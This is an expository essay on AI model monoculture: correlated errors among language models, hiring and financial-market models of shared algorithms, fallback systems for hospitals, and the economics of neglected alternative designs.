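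Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the explanation in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by applying item response theory to the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper with Kim.) The 2026 analysis treated each answer option as a separate item so that the difficulty estimates would also account for tempting wrong options. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

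This suggests that the models are much more independent than the earlier papers implied, but the method may understate the correlation between similar models. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, and the correlation between those models almost disappeared, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted people's incomes.

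This happens because the method has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample misses a question, the method counts it as very hard and detects no shared flaw. For example, if every model misread the hospitals' abbreviation, the method would attribute the error to difficulty, even if any ward clerk could read the abbreviation easily.

Jo and his co-authors also prove that a sufficiently elaborate description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. Any measurement of independence therefore depends on a prior decision about which similarities to discount. They reach different conclusions for the two leaderboards. For HELM, they say that the data cannot show whether the models are independent or so alike that their similarity can't be detected. For Hugging Face, they allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one,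 and the models fell into two clusters. The clusters corresponded to who had made the models and how, not to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and his co-authors take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on how the answer will be used. In the 100-question example, the fallback is right on 12 of the 20 questions that the main model misses. If errors had fallen at random, it would have been right on 16. A hospital that wants to know how often both models will fail a patient needs the unadjusted figure, because a patient whose referral both models misread is no better off if the referral was hard. The adjusted figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a differently built model. A third model might help if the 8 shared errors come from a gap in the text that all developers train on, but it will not help much if they come from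 illegible referrals.

### Why better models agree more

Mistakes in the tests may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and all 37 missed the same 160. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23 per cent of them on a typical question. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes at least some of this unanimity to flaws in the test.

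Flawed test questions increasingly make models' errors look alike as the models improve. In an invented test with four options per question, 2 questions in every 100 have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models otherwise err at random. If each model knows half the answers, they agree on about 34 per cent of the questions that both appear to miss, which is close to chance. If each knows 95 per cent, they agree on about 87 per cent, even though they are just as independent as before. This is because most of the questions they both appear to miss are ones that they answered correctly and the test marked wrong.

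A faulty answer key cannot fully explain the link, because the link also appears in a task that has no answer key. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, seven models each decided how much to buy or sell in 64 invented market situations, repeating each one five times. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that followed the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how closely the remainder matched within each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability matched more closely. Ability and shared provider together accounted for 48 to 58 per cent of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the ability test, and sharing a provider made no statistically detectable difference.

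The figures come from only seven models, so the 21 pairs are not independent pieces of evidence, and several of the models were their developers' smaller, cheaper ones. The remainder is also not the same as error, because the situations differed in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions as well as in the price gap. Two competent traders could respond to those features in the same sensible way and look correlated, which is another form of the problem of difficulty.

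I think capable models in all these results are picking up the same real features of a question or a market. That is useful while the features are reliable. The same researchers also simulated whole markets, varying the share of AI traders and having the rest trade at random. With sound information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In all-AI markets, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. Each simulated market used a single AI model, so the experiment shows the danger of a shared false input but not how much a mixture of models would have reduced it.

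The models good enough for a buyer to use as a fallback are also the most likely to share the main model's mistakes.

### Finding models that fail differently

If company names are a poor guide to independence, a buyer needs some other way to tell which models will fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026) proposes one that needs no access to a model's inner workings. It relies on file compression. When two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than it would need for each separately. If *C* is the compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

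[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

For example, two replies that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6.

The researchers collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the distances between the models' replies. They then scrambled the order of the bytes in every reply, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distances that was predictable from the scrambled replies. The remainder reflected how the models ordered their text rather than which characters they used most. The researchers then tested whether this remainder predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

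More distant models shared modestly fewer failures. After allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning in their replies, the average rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four when each was taken alone. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance fell from 0.167 among the least distant pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared failure, as the excess was about 0.14 both for pairs whose replies meant much the same and for pairs whose replies differed most.

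The chance baseline is better than one based on random guessing because it accounts for how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. But it uses each model's overall error rate on a benchmark, so models that fail the same hard questions can still appear correlated. A correlation of about −0.2 also leaves most of the variation unexplained. The paper does not test whether choosing distant models makes a group of them more reliable, which a buyer would want to know. Scrambling was also essential, because under the raw compression distance, more distant pairs shared slightly more failures, not fewer.

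### When each decision concerns a person

AI is often used to judge people, and the worry is that every model will reject the same person. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) evaluates 50 language models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the instructions. The models were measurably similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the instructions also changed some of a single model's predictions.

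Kim and his co-authors found that applicants in a simulated job market were rejected by every firm more often than they would have been by chance. Twenty firms each picked one of 20 models at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. If all the firms had used the same model, it would have been 75 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20 per cent figure does not measure injustice.

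The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a person escapes total exclusion if even one model disagrees with the rest. Total exclusion can therefore be rare even when most models agree most of the time. This helps an applicant who can try many employers, but a hospital with one main system and one fallback has only two chances, and it cannot count on the fallback to differ from the main system.

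The effect of changing instructions supports Schneier's point about local differences, because hospitals that each write their own instructions for a shared model will not make exactly the same mistakes.

### Taking over and checking

When the main model is unavailable, the fallback's accuracy determines how many referrals go wrong. A fallback that made exactly the same mistakes as the main model would keep the service at its usual standard. High agreement on wrong answers is therefore no objection to a fallback against outages, provided that the two systems don't depend on the same machines, network or supplier. Benchmarks don't measure these shared dependencies.

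Shared mistakes become harmful when the second model is used to catch the first one's errors. If the two models in the 100-question example chose the same wrong answer on 5 of the 8 questions that both miss, a hospital that investigated every disagreement would have 27 to look into. Fifteen would be errors by the main model, and 12 would be errors by the checker alone. The main model's other 5 errors would go unnoticed. For this use, the right measure is how often the models agree when both are wrong, but the hospital would have to measure it on its own referrals, because a rate from a general-knowledge test could be far too high or too low.

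Models that grade other models tend to favour those that make similar mistakes. Goel and his co-authors had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the grader's, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because more accurate models resemble good graders more, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

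## Why users converge on the same model

Users reduce variety further by choosing the same AI system even when others are available, usually because it is slightly better than the rest. Researchers have worked out the consequences most fully for hiring, where firms choose between a shared ranking of applicants and rankings of their own. The ranking systems in these hiring models never fail, so the models can show whether sharing a system does harm in normal operation. They are a less certain guide to whether anyone will keep a fallback in case it fails.

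### Two firms and three candidates

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it, so each relies on a ranking that contains mistakes. A firm can make a private ranking, say by having a manager read the applications, or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either private ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

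Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by a number *q*, so a *q* of 0 means a perfect ranking and a *q* of 1 a random one. If *q* is 0.50 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm, a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time.

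| | Other firm ranks privately | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks privately | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

*Expected value of this firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.*

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does. If the rival ranks privately, adopting the algorithm raises a firm's expected hire from 6.21 to 6.38. If the rival already uses it, adopting raises the figure from 6.14 to 6.18. So both firms adopt and each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if the algorithm did not exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which building a new road slows every driver.

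The algorithm raises the expected value of the first hire from 7.14 to 7.36, but it lowers that of the second from 5.27 to 5.00, which more than cancels the gain. The loss comes from the cases in which the algorithm ranks the candidate worth 5 first. The first firm hires that candidate, leaving the second firm to choose between the candidates worth 10 and 0. The algorithm ranks the 10 above the 0 in only 68 per cent of these cases, because when it ranks the 10 too low, it often ranks it last. A fresh private ranking, though less accurate overall, places the 10 above the 0 in 76 per cent of cases.

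Firms that share an algorithm can be worse off even when it works as advertised, because they lose a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee that has to hire two people. After hiring its first choice, the committee can take the runner-up from the same list or meet again the next day and draw up a new one. Under the conditions of their theorem, it should meet again.

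By the theorem, however accurate the private rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that traps both firms in this way. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do better with its own ranking if the algorithm were only as accurate as a private ranking, but would adopt the algorithm too if it were nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so adopting gains it nothing. The rival's adoption has already hurt it, though, because a rival with a better ranking leaves weaker candidates behind. Both firms are therefore worse off than if each used a private ranking. A very slightly more accurate algorithm makes adoption the clear choice for each firm, but the improvement is too small to make up the loss.

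### How small the loss is

In the example, each firm loses about 0.03 out of 6.21, or half of one per cent. Both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only in a narrow range, when its *q* is between 0.450 and 0.468. Above that range, only one firm adopts it and the other keeps its private ranking. Below it, both firms adopt it and do better than they would with private rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's figures are similarly modest. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4 per cent. In a case with three firms, each firm's expected hire drops from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another common description of rankings, sharing a ranking does no harm. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

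However, the right benchmark for judging whether there is too little diversity is the best arrangement, not two private rankings. In the example, the best arrangement has one firm using the algorithm and the other using its private ranking, for a total of 12.53. Two private rankings give 12.41, and two copies of the algorithm give 12.36. If both firms used the algorithm and one went back to its private ranking, it would lose about 0.035 and its rival would gain about 0.20. In terms of the earlier inequality, *c* exceeds *b* by 0.035, and *e* is 0.20. Diversity is too low for any algorithm with a *q* between about 0.40 and 0.468, a range nearly four times as wide as the one in which both firms end up worse off than they were with private rankings.

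Percentages can also mislead here, because they depend on what counts as zero. Suppose each hire costs the firm 6.2 in wages. The two firms would then make a combined profit of 0.13 if they used different rankings, but a combined loss of 0.04 if both used the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that sharing an algorithm can turn a gain into a loss in this way, which makes a ratio meaningless as a measure of the harm.

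### Many firms and the highest of many scores

Two firms can offer each candidate only one extra chance. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms, where applicants outnumber the jobs and have preferences among the firms. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. In the monoculture, all firms see the same error for a given applicant, and in the polyculture each firm's error is independent. The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

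All firms in this model end up with the same pass mark. An applicant finds a job if at least one firm scores them above it, so in a polyculture only the applicant's highest score matters. Peng and Garg prove that if very large errors are rare enough, the highest score becomes an excellent guide to an applicant's quality as the number of firms grows, and in the limit the firms hire only the best applicants. In a monoculture, each applicant has only one score, so the firms make the same mistakes no matter how many firms there are. With enough firms, a polyculture therefore hires better applicants than a monoculture, even if each firm's own evaluation is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

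For example, suppose that errors are spread evenly over a range of one point and that one applicant is worth 0.3 points more than another. At a single firm, the weaker applicant gets the higher score about 25 per cent of the time. With ten firms, the weaker applicant's best score beats the stronger one's best only about 1 per cent of the time. Both applicants are likely to get close to the largest possible error in their favour from at least one firm, so the real difference between them usually determines whose best score is higher.

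This depends on errors being bounded or large errors quickly becoming rarer, as they do in a normal distribution. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) proves the opposite for *long-tailed* errors, where someone overrated by a huge amount could almost as easily have been overrated by a little more. With many firms, the pass mark is very high, and the people who clear it are those whom some firm has wildly overestimated. A real advantage of 0.3 points barely changes an applicant's chance of being one of them. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a job approaches the same value regardless of ability, so a shared algorithm with any accuracy would do better.

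Exponential errors lie between these two cases, and in Peng and Garg's simulations with them, adding colleges hardly changed which students found a place. The value of independent judgment therefore depends on how bad its worst mistakes are. A manager who is usually a little off adds useful information, but one who occasionally mistakes a very weak candidate for an excellent one may add none, because in a large market that candidate needs to find only one such manager.

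Applicants may view monoculture differently from firms. The number of jobs in the model is fixed, so monoculture changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. Everyone hired in a monoculture gets their first choice, because if one firm wants an applicant, they all do. Applicants therefore do better on average under monoculture, although some strong applicants with an unlucky score are less likely to find any job. Peng and Garg also find that sending more applications helps in a polyculture but not in a monoculture, which matters if richer applicants can afford to send more.

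### At worst a factor of two

Unlike Peng and Garg's model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) lets firms choose whether to share a ranking. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the two-firm model with Raghavan.) It allows any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. The paper calculates the *price of anarchy*, which is the best achievable total welfare divided by total welfare in the worst outcome where firms choose in their own interest and no single firm would gain by changing its ranking. This ratio is at most 2, so the firms' hires in any such outcome are worth at least half of what the best arrangement would have produced.

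The proof compares the actual outcome with the best arrangement. When a firm's turn comes, the candidate it would have hired in the best arrangement is either still available or already hired by a firm earlier in the queue. If the candidates already hired account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the proof is complete, because their value is part of the actual total.

Otherwise, more than half the value of the best arrangement lies in candidates who are still available. Any firm could switch to the ranking it would have used in that arrangement, and it would then hire either the candidate it would have hired there or someone higher on the ranking. What each firm would get by switching alone adds up to more than half the best total. No firm wants to switch, so their actual hires must be worth at least that much.

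The step about "someone higher on the same list" assumes that a candidate in a higher place is at least as good on average. This follows from a condition that Robert Kleinberg and colleagues call *stochastic consistency*. For any two candidates and the two places they occupy, with everyone else's place fixed, the ranking must be at least as likely to put the two in the right order as in the wrong one. The Mallows model meets this condition, and so do rankings with normally distributed errors.

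A ranking that is biased against some group may not meet it. If the right order can be less likely than the wrong one by up to a fraction δ, the limit rises to

1 + 1/(1 − δ)².

That is 2.2 when δ is 0.1 and 5 when δ is 0.5. Without restrictions on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The factor of 2 is a worst case, not an estimate. In the three-candidate example, the ratio is 12.53 to 12.36, or 1.01. To get close to 2, the paper uses a hypothetical, enormous pool in which one candidate is worth 1, another slightly less and the rest nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top. If every firm uses the first ranking, they hire the best candidate but almost certainly miss the other good one. The firms would do best if they all used the second ranking, which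 is also a monoculture, so the loss comes from settling on the wrong ranking and variety would not fix it.

The bound rules out a disaster within the model, and the paper describes this answer as reassuring. But a market could lose 40 per cent of its potential value and still satisfy the bound, and few people would call that market efficient. The proof also requires that no candidate have negative value, so it doesn't cover the firms that paid 6.2 in wages.

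### Hedden and Raghavan's defence

Hedden and Raghavan use this bound to defend monoculture. Raghavan was also one of the people who first raised concerns about monoculture, as a co-author of the two-firm model.

They argue that the advantage of polyculture in these models depends on an unrealistic assumption of independent errors. The advantage shrinks as errors overlap. Human recruiters share prejudices, tending to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Algorithms from different suppliers learn from overlapping data and read the same CVs and online profiles. The measured similarities between language models support this point, although how much of that similarity reflects shared flaws is still disputed.

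The defence also relies on competition: a firm can profit from information that the shared algorithm misses, so Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to leave newcomers no significant edge. The three-candidate example shows the limit of this argument. There, a private ranking contains new information, and using it would raise the total value of the two hires, but the firm still prefers the algorithm because most of the benefit would go to its rival. Competition rewards a firm only for its own share of the information's value, which may be much less than the total.

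Their third argument is that a monoculture can contain a polyculture. Someone could average the scores that all the separate algorithms would have given and supply the result to every firm. This ensemble could always match the polyculture by reproducing its results, and it can often do better. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, in which the spread of each firm's errors was half the spread of the candidates' true values. For every number of firms they tried, the ensemble produced the best hires, followed closely by polyculture and then, by a wider margin, an ordinary monoculture.

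The ensemble does better because it uses all the information in every decision. If ten firms make independent errors of typical size 0.5, the average of their scores has a typical error of about 0.16. In a polyculture, each firm still makes its own choice with an error of 0.5, and the market combines the information only indirectly. But these simulations assume independent errors, as do the models they were used to criticise. This assumption makes both the ensemble and the polyculture look better than they would if all the algorithms shared some errors, which averaging can't remove.

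Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble. If one algorithm used a personality test and another searched social media, a central supplier would have to pay for both, and the second might add too little to be worth its cost. If the ensemble is supposed to replace the judgment of hundreds of hiring managers, someone has to keep asking those managers for their opinions, which defeats the purpose of having an algorithm.

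### Nobody tries the alternative

Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection in how people learn over time. The problem can arise when people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop choosing it, so its record cannot recover. In a monoculture, everyone sees the same record and makes the same mistake. Separate groups in a polyculture keep separate records, and the better option probably won't have bad luck in all of them.

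In simulations with 1,000 people choosing in turn, the combined record was more likely to identify the better option when there were more separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely than a polyculture to get this wrong.

The problem may be smaller in practice. Large online platforms already show users some less promising results to learn about them, and a small amount of randomness or difference in taste can lead to enough exploration. In hiring, firms that agree on the best candidate can't all hire that person, so some have to try others. Even so, in a simulated market with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms made better hires and learned more about who was good under polyculture than under ordinary monoculture. Firms using an ensemble made better hires than under either and learned about as much as under polyculture.

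Choosing an AI model has the same structure, although Hedden and Raghavan don't discuss it in these terms. Once all ten hospitals in a region use one model, none of them finds out whether another model has become better at sorting local referrals. A hospital that ran a trial would pay for it, and the other nine could read the results for free. Public benchmarks reduce the problem, but they don't contain the region's own referrals. All ten hospitals can therefore keep using the same model after it has lost the advantage that led them to choose it.

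### When adoption by some attracts others

In the hiring example, convergence partly limits itself because a firm gains 0.18 by adopting the algorithm if its rival ranks privately, but only 0.035 if the rival has already adopted it. If the algorithm were slightly less accurate, the second firm would not adopt it.

In the financial model of *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, each trader who adopts an AI makes it more attractive to others, for three reasons. When many traders act on the same prediction, their trades help make it come true, so the AI looks more accurate than it is. As more traders use similar strategies, they can also buy and sell with less effect on prices. And a fund manager whose decision goes wrong is more likely to be dismissed for departing from the consensus than for making the same mistake as everyone else.

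The result can be a tipping point. In an invented example, ten banks each decide whether to adopt a shared AI system. The benefit to each bank is the pressure to conform, measured in points, plus one point for every other bank that has adopted the system. Adoption costs two of the banks 1 point each and the other eight 6 points each. If the pressure is 2, the two banks with low costs adopt, but the others stay out because they would gain only 4 points. If the pressure rises to 5, the benefit to the others becomes 7 points and they all join. If the pressure then falls back to 2, all ten banks keep the system, because each now gets 11 points from it, 2 from the pressure and 9 from the other banks.

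The paper adds that the monoculture becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, because staff at institutions that rely on AI lose the skill to judge investments without it. Managers would then give up the AI only if the pressure to conform fell well below the level at which they first adopted it.

In the paper's model, users are trapped into choosing the same AI only if the combined attraction of joining the others exceeds a threshold, which depends on risk aversion, volatility and market depth. The paper offers some evidence of shared errors from the quarterly holdings of American investment institutions. Among institutions that disclosed using AI, returns were about as spread out in stressful periods as in calm ones, while among the rest the spread was 41 per cent greater under stress. This is consistent with AI users sharing errors in both calm and stressful periods, but the data contain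 few crises and the paper describes the test as weak.

### From hiring to fallbacks

The hiring results do not carry over directly to protection against rare failures. Hedden and Raghavan say that medicine has an importantly different structure and leave it to future work. In hiring, a candidate can take only one job, so a firm with the same ranking as its rival often finds that its first choice has gone. A private ranking is valuable to a firm only because it reduces this competition. Hospitals don't compete for correct answers about their referrals, so on an ordinary day ten of them can share a model without getting in one another's way. They therefore have even less reason than firms to choose different models.

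Patients also lack the protection that a large job market gives applicants. In Peng and Garg's polyculture, an underrated applicant can apply to many firms and needs only one high score. If one hospital misreads a patient's referral, the patient will rarely be able to have it read at many other hospitals.

The bound of 2 is also of little use for assessing rare failures, because it applies to the total value of hires, whereas the harm from a shared outage may grow faster than the number of users affected. In the earlier example, 100 users who count only their own failures all stay on one system, with an expected loss of 200, although moving 40 of them to a slightly worse system would reduce the loss to about 123. If a day's service to all 100 is worth 10,000 before any losses, total welfare is 9,800 instead of about 9,877. The price of anarchy is therefore only 1.008, even though moving the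 40 users would avoid nearly two-fifths of the expected loss from failures.

If every hospital gets its answers through the same ensemble service, a fault in that service cuts off answers to all of them at once, so an ensemble doesn't replace diversity among hospitals' AI systems. It can still produce better answers in normal operation and may keep running if one of its models drops out.

Of the three attractions in the financial model, only the danger of standing out obviously applies to hospitals. A hospital executive who chose an unusual model that failed would have to explain the choice, while one whose model failed along with everyone else's could say that other hospitals had chosen it too. The other two attractions don't clearly apply, because a model that sorts referrals doesn't become right when many hospitals use it, and hospitals don't trade in a market that gets deeper as they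 become more alike. Hospitals may also choose a popular model because their staff already know it or because its supplier improves it with data from users.

This pressure can keep users on a shared system even when they bear all the losses from failing together. In the earlier version of the 100-user example where users bear those losses, the first to leave gains about 1.9 units a day, and others follow until 40 have left. Now suppose that anyone who leaves also faces criticism equivalent to a loss of 2 units a day until ten users have left. Nobody will go first, so all 100 stay. If ten left together, the criticism would stop, and others would follow out of self-interest until 40 had left.

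## Why developers may neglect alternative designs

Even if ten users agreed to leave a shared system together, they would need another system to move to, and it would need a different design if they wanted to escape the first system's mistakes. Someone has to develop that design before anybody needs it, and the economics of innovation gives reason to expect that too few people will try.

### Improving something that does not sell yet

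In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) makes this argument about research in general, using cars as his first example. Until the 2000s, carmakers focused almost all their research on petrol vehicles, although people widely expected a large market for alternatives as oil prices rose. An engineer who improved the electric car in 1990 could have sold very few. By the time buyers arrived, someone else would probably have had a better one, perhaps based on the engineer's work, and would have earned the profits.

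Acemoglu, whose chapter first circulated in 2011, simplifies this to an example with one scientist and two periods. The scientist divides one unit of time between a technology that sells now and an alternative that will replace it in the second period with probability *p*. Spending *x* units of time on a technology improves it with probability *h*(*x*), with diminishing returns, and an improvement multiplies its quality by 1 + λ. With probability *v*, other scientists build a better version of the scientist's work before anything sells in the second period, and the scientist then earns nothing more from it.

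If *x* is the time spent on the current technology, a scientist who wants to earn as much as possible chooses it so that

*h*′(*x*)[1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)] = *h*′(1 − *x*)*p*(1 − *v*).

The left side is the return on a little more work on the current technology, which sells at once and may sell again later. The right side is the return on the alternative, which pays only if it takes over and nobody has bettered it. A planner who cares about total output, whoever earns it, would choose *x* so that

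*h*′(*x*)[1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*v*(1 + λ)] = *h*′(1 − *x*)[*p*(1 − *v*) + *pv*(1 + λ)].

The extra terms are the value of what other people build on the scientist's work. (The chapter's printed objective for the planner leaves out a factor of 1 + λ in one place, but this condition is right.)

To illustrate the size of the gap, suppose that the chance of success is √*x*, the alternative has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and each improvement raises quality by 50 per cent.

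| Chance that others overtake the scientist | Scientist's time on the alternative | Planner's choice | Chance of an improved alternative: scientist | Chance of an improved alternative: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 12.9% | 20% | 36% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 15.0% | 5% | 39% |

*An illustration of the two conditions, not an estimate for any real technology.*

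When there is no overtaking, the scientist and the planner agree, so the scientist neglects the alternative only because somebody else might take the reward. As that risk grows, the scientist gives up on the alternative, but the planner wants more work on it because each improvement is more likely to become the base for another.

The loss in average output is smaller than the table might suggest. The scientist's choice yields about 1.4 per cent less value than the planner's when the chance of overtaking is 50 per cent, and about 6 per cent less when it is 90 per cent. But the last two columns would matter more to a region whose main system has just become unusable.

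### Royalties and large companies

The result depends on how patents work. An inventor whose work goes far enough beyond an earlier invention owes the earlier inventor no royalties, and patents expire after 20 years. Acemoglu accepts that a different system could fix the problem in principle, but it would have to make every later innovator in laser technology, for example, pay royalties to Einstein, Heisenberg and Bohr.

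Partial royalties would reduce the neglect of the alternative but not eliminate it. If the chance of overtaking is 90 per cent and the scientist receives 30 per cent of the value of any later improvement, the share of time spent on the alternative rises from 0.2 to 3.9 per cent, still far below the planner's 15 per cent. With 100 per cent royalties, the two conditions become identical.

The same calculation applies to a company that receives no royalties but expects to make 30 per cent of the later improvements itself. Acemoglu's larger model has so many scientists that none can expect to build on their own work. Only a handful of companies train the leading AI models, so each can expect to recover some of the later value of its own research. This makes the AI industry less prone to this kind of neglect than the larger model implies, though rivals can also profit from a company's research.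 In 2017, Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind most of today's language models, and Google's rivals built their products on it.

### When a small effort is too small

In the larger model, each of many products has a current version and an alternative that replaces it at a random time. If every scientist works on current versions, none can earn more by switching. Acemoglu proves that moving a few scientists to the alternatives would raise long-run growth if replacements happen often enough. The required rate is high, since under his assumptions users would have to abandon each product at least as often as scientists improve it.

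Few real technologies change that fast. But the theorem concerns moving a few scientists, and moving many can be worthwhile even when technologies change much more slowly. Suppose that scientists improve each product by 15 per cent about once a year, and that an alternative replaces it about once a decade. An alternative that nobody works on stays ten improvements behind, at a quarter of the quality, and is four times as easy to improve. Working on it pays a scientist less than a tenth as much as working on the current version.

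If nobody works on the alternatives, Acemoglu's formula gives long-run growth of 7.5 per cent a year. Moving 5 per cent of the scientists to the alternatives lowers growth to 6.8 per cent, while moving 25 per cent raises it to 8.7 per cent. Growth falls with the smaller move because neglected alternatives already benefit from some improvements made elsewhere, and a little extra work mostly duplicates those.

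Kortum's (2012) *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* gives a simpler version, in which profit-seeking researchers split between the two technologies if the alternative is easy enough to improve. They split because each extra researcher on the alternative shortens how long the others can profit from their inventions. Suppose the alternative is twice as easy to improve, improvements to a product arrive once a year, replacements happen every five years on average, and people discount the future at 5 per cent a year. By Kortum's formula, 7.5 per cent of research then goes to the alternative, whereas the planner would put all of it there to be ready for the next replacement.

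So researchers left to themselves still do too little work on the alternative, but they are more diverse than they would be under the planner. Kortum points out that Acemoglu's conclusion about diversity holds here only if "diversity" means work on the alternative. The difference matters for the hospitals, which would still have only one kind of model if a planner moved every developer to the next design.

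Kortum also doubts that fear of being overtaken holds alternatives back. He thinks good electric cars were slow to arrive because batteries were poor, and that improving batteries took a large group of researchers who could learn from one another. On this view, neglected technologies lack a critical mass of researchers, and more competition would attract them, at least up to a point. He calls the argument speculative, but if it is right, a lone developer of an unusual AI design might achieve very little, even with a guaranteed reward.

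### Researchers with other motives

Some people work on unfashionable ideas regardless of the money. Acemoglu shows that such differences can partly correct the shortfall, whether they come from ability, from optimism about the alternative or from plain interest. In the two-period example with a 50 per cent chance of overtaking, suppose that one scientist in ten works only on the alternative and the rest follow their financial interest. The alternative then gets 13.5 per cent of all research time, slightly more than the planner's 12.9. (The planner would still rather have everyone do some of both, because the first hours on either technology are the most productive.)

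Differences in ability alone may have to be enormous to draw scientists to alternatives. In the example with replacements once a decade, a scientist would have to be at least eleven times as good as average at improving alternatives for that work to pay as well as the usual kind. Acemoglu sees this as a possible justification for universities and independent laboratories, since a profit-seeking employer would steer its researchers back to current products. He also warns that greater variety among researchers doesn't always help, because too many of them could end up working on alternatives.

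Inventing an AI design can cost much less than making it usable. An academic with unusual interests can test a new design on a small model. Turning it into a system that could take over a hospital's referrals may require the kind of training run that the second international safety assessment priced at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few university departments can afford.

### How often the lead changes

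The chance of being overtaken looks high in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The lead has continued to move. By the account of Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Newer versions of both, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top two places by the time of Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

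Which model leads also depends on the test. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival index compiled by Artificial Analysis. But in a November ranking based on users' blind votes, the Google model came first and Fable 5.2 seventh, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Only 26 Elo points separated the top ten, which means users would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54 per cent of the time.

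All this is good evidence against the claim that one developer has the market to itself, but it is weaker than 17 changes in the lead might suggest, because Epoch AI counts models, not companies. Three of the six longest leads on its list ended when one OpenAI model replaced another: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. The last change was from 150.0 to 150.5 points, far inside the margin of error.

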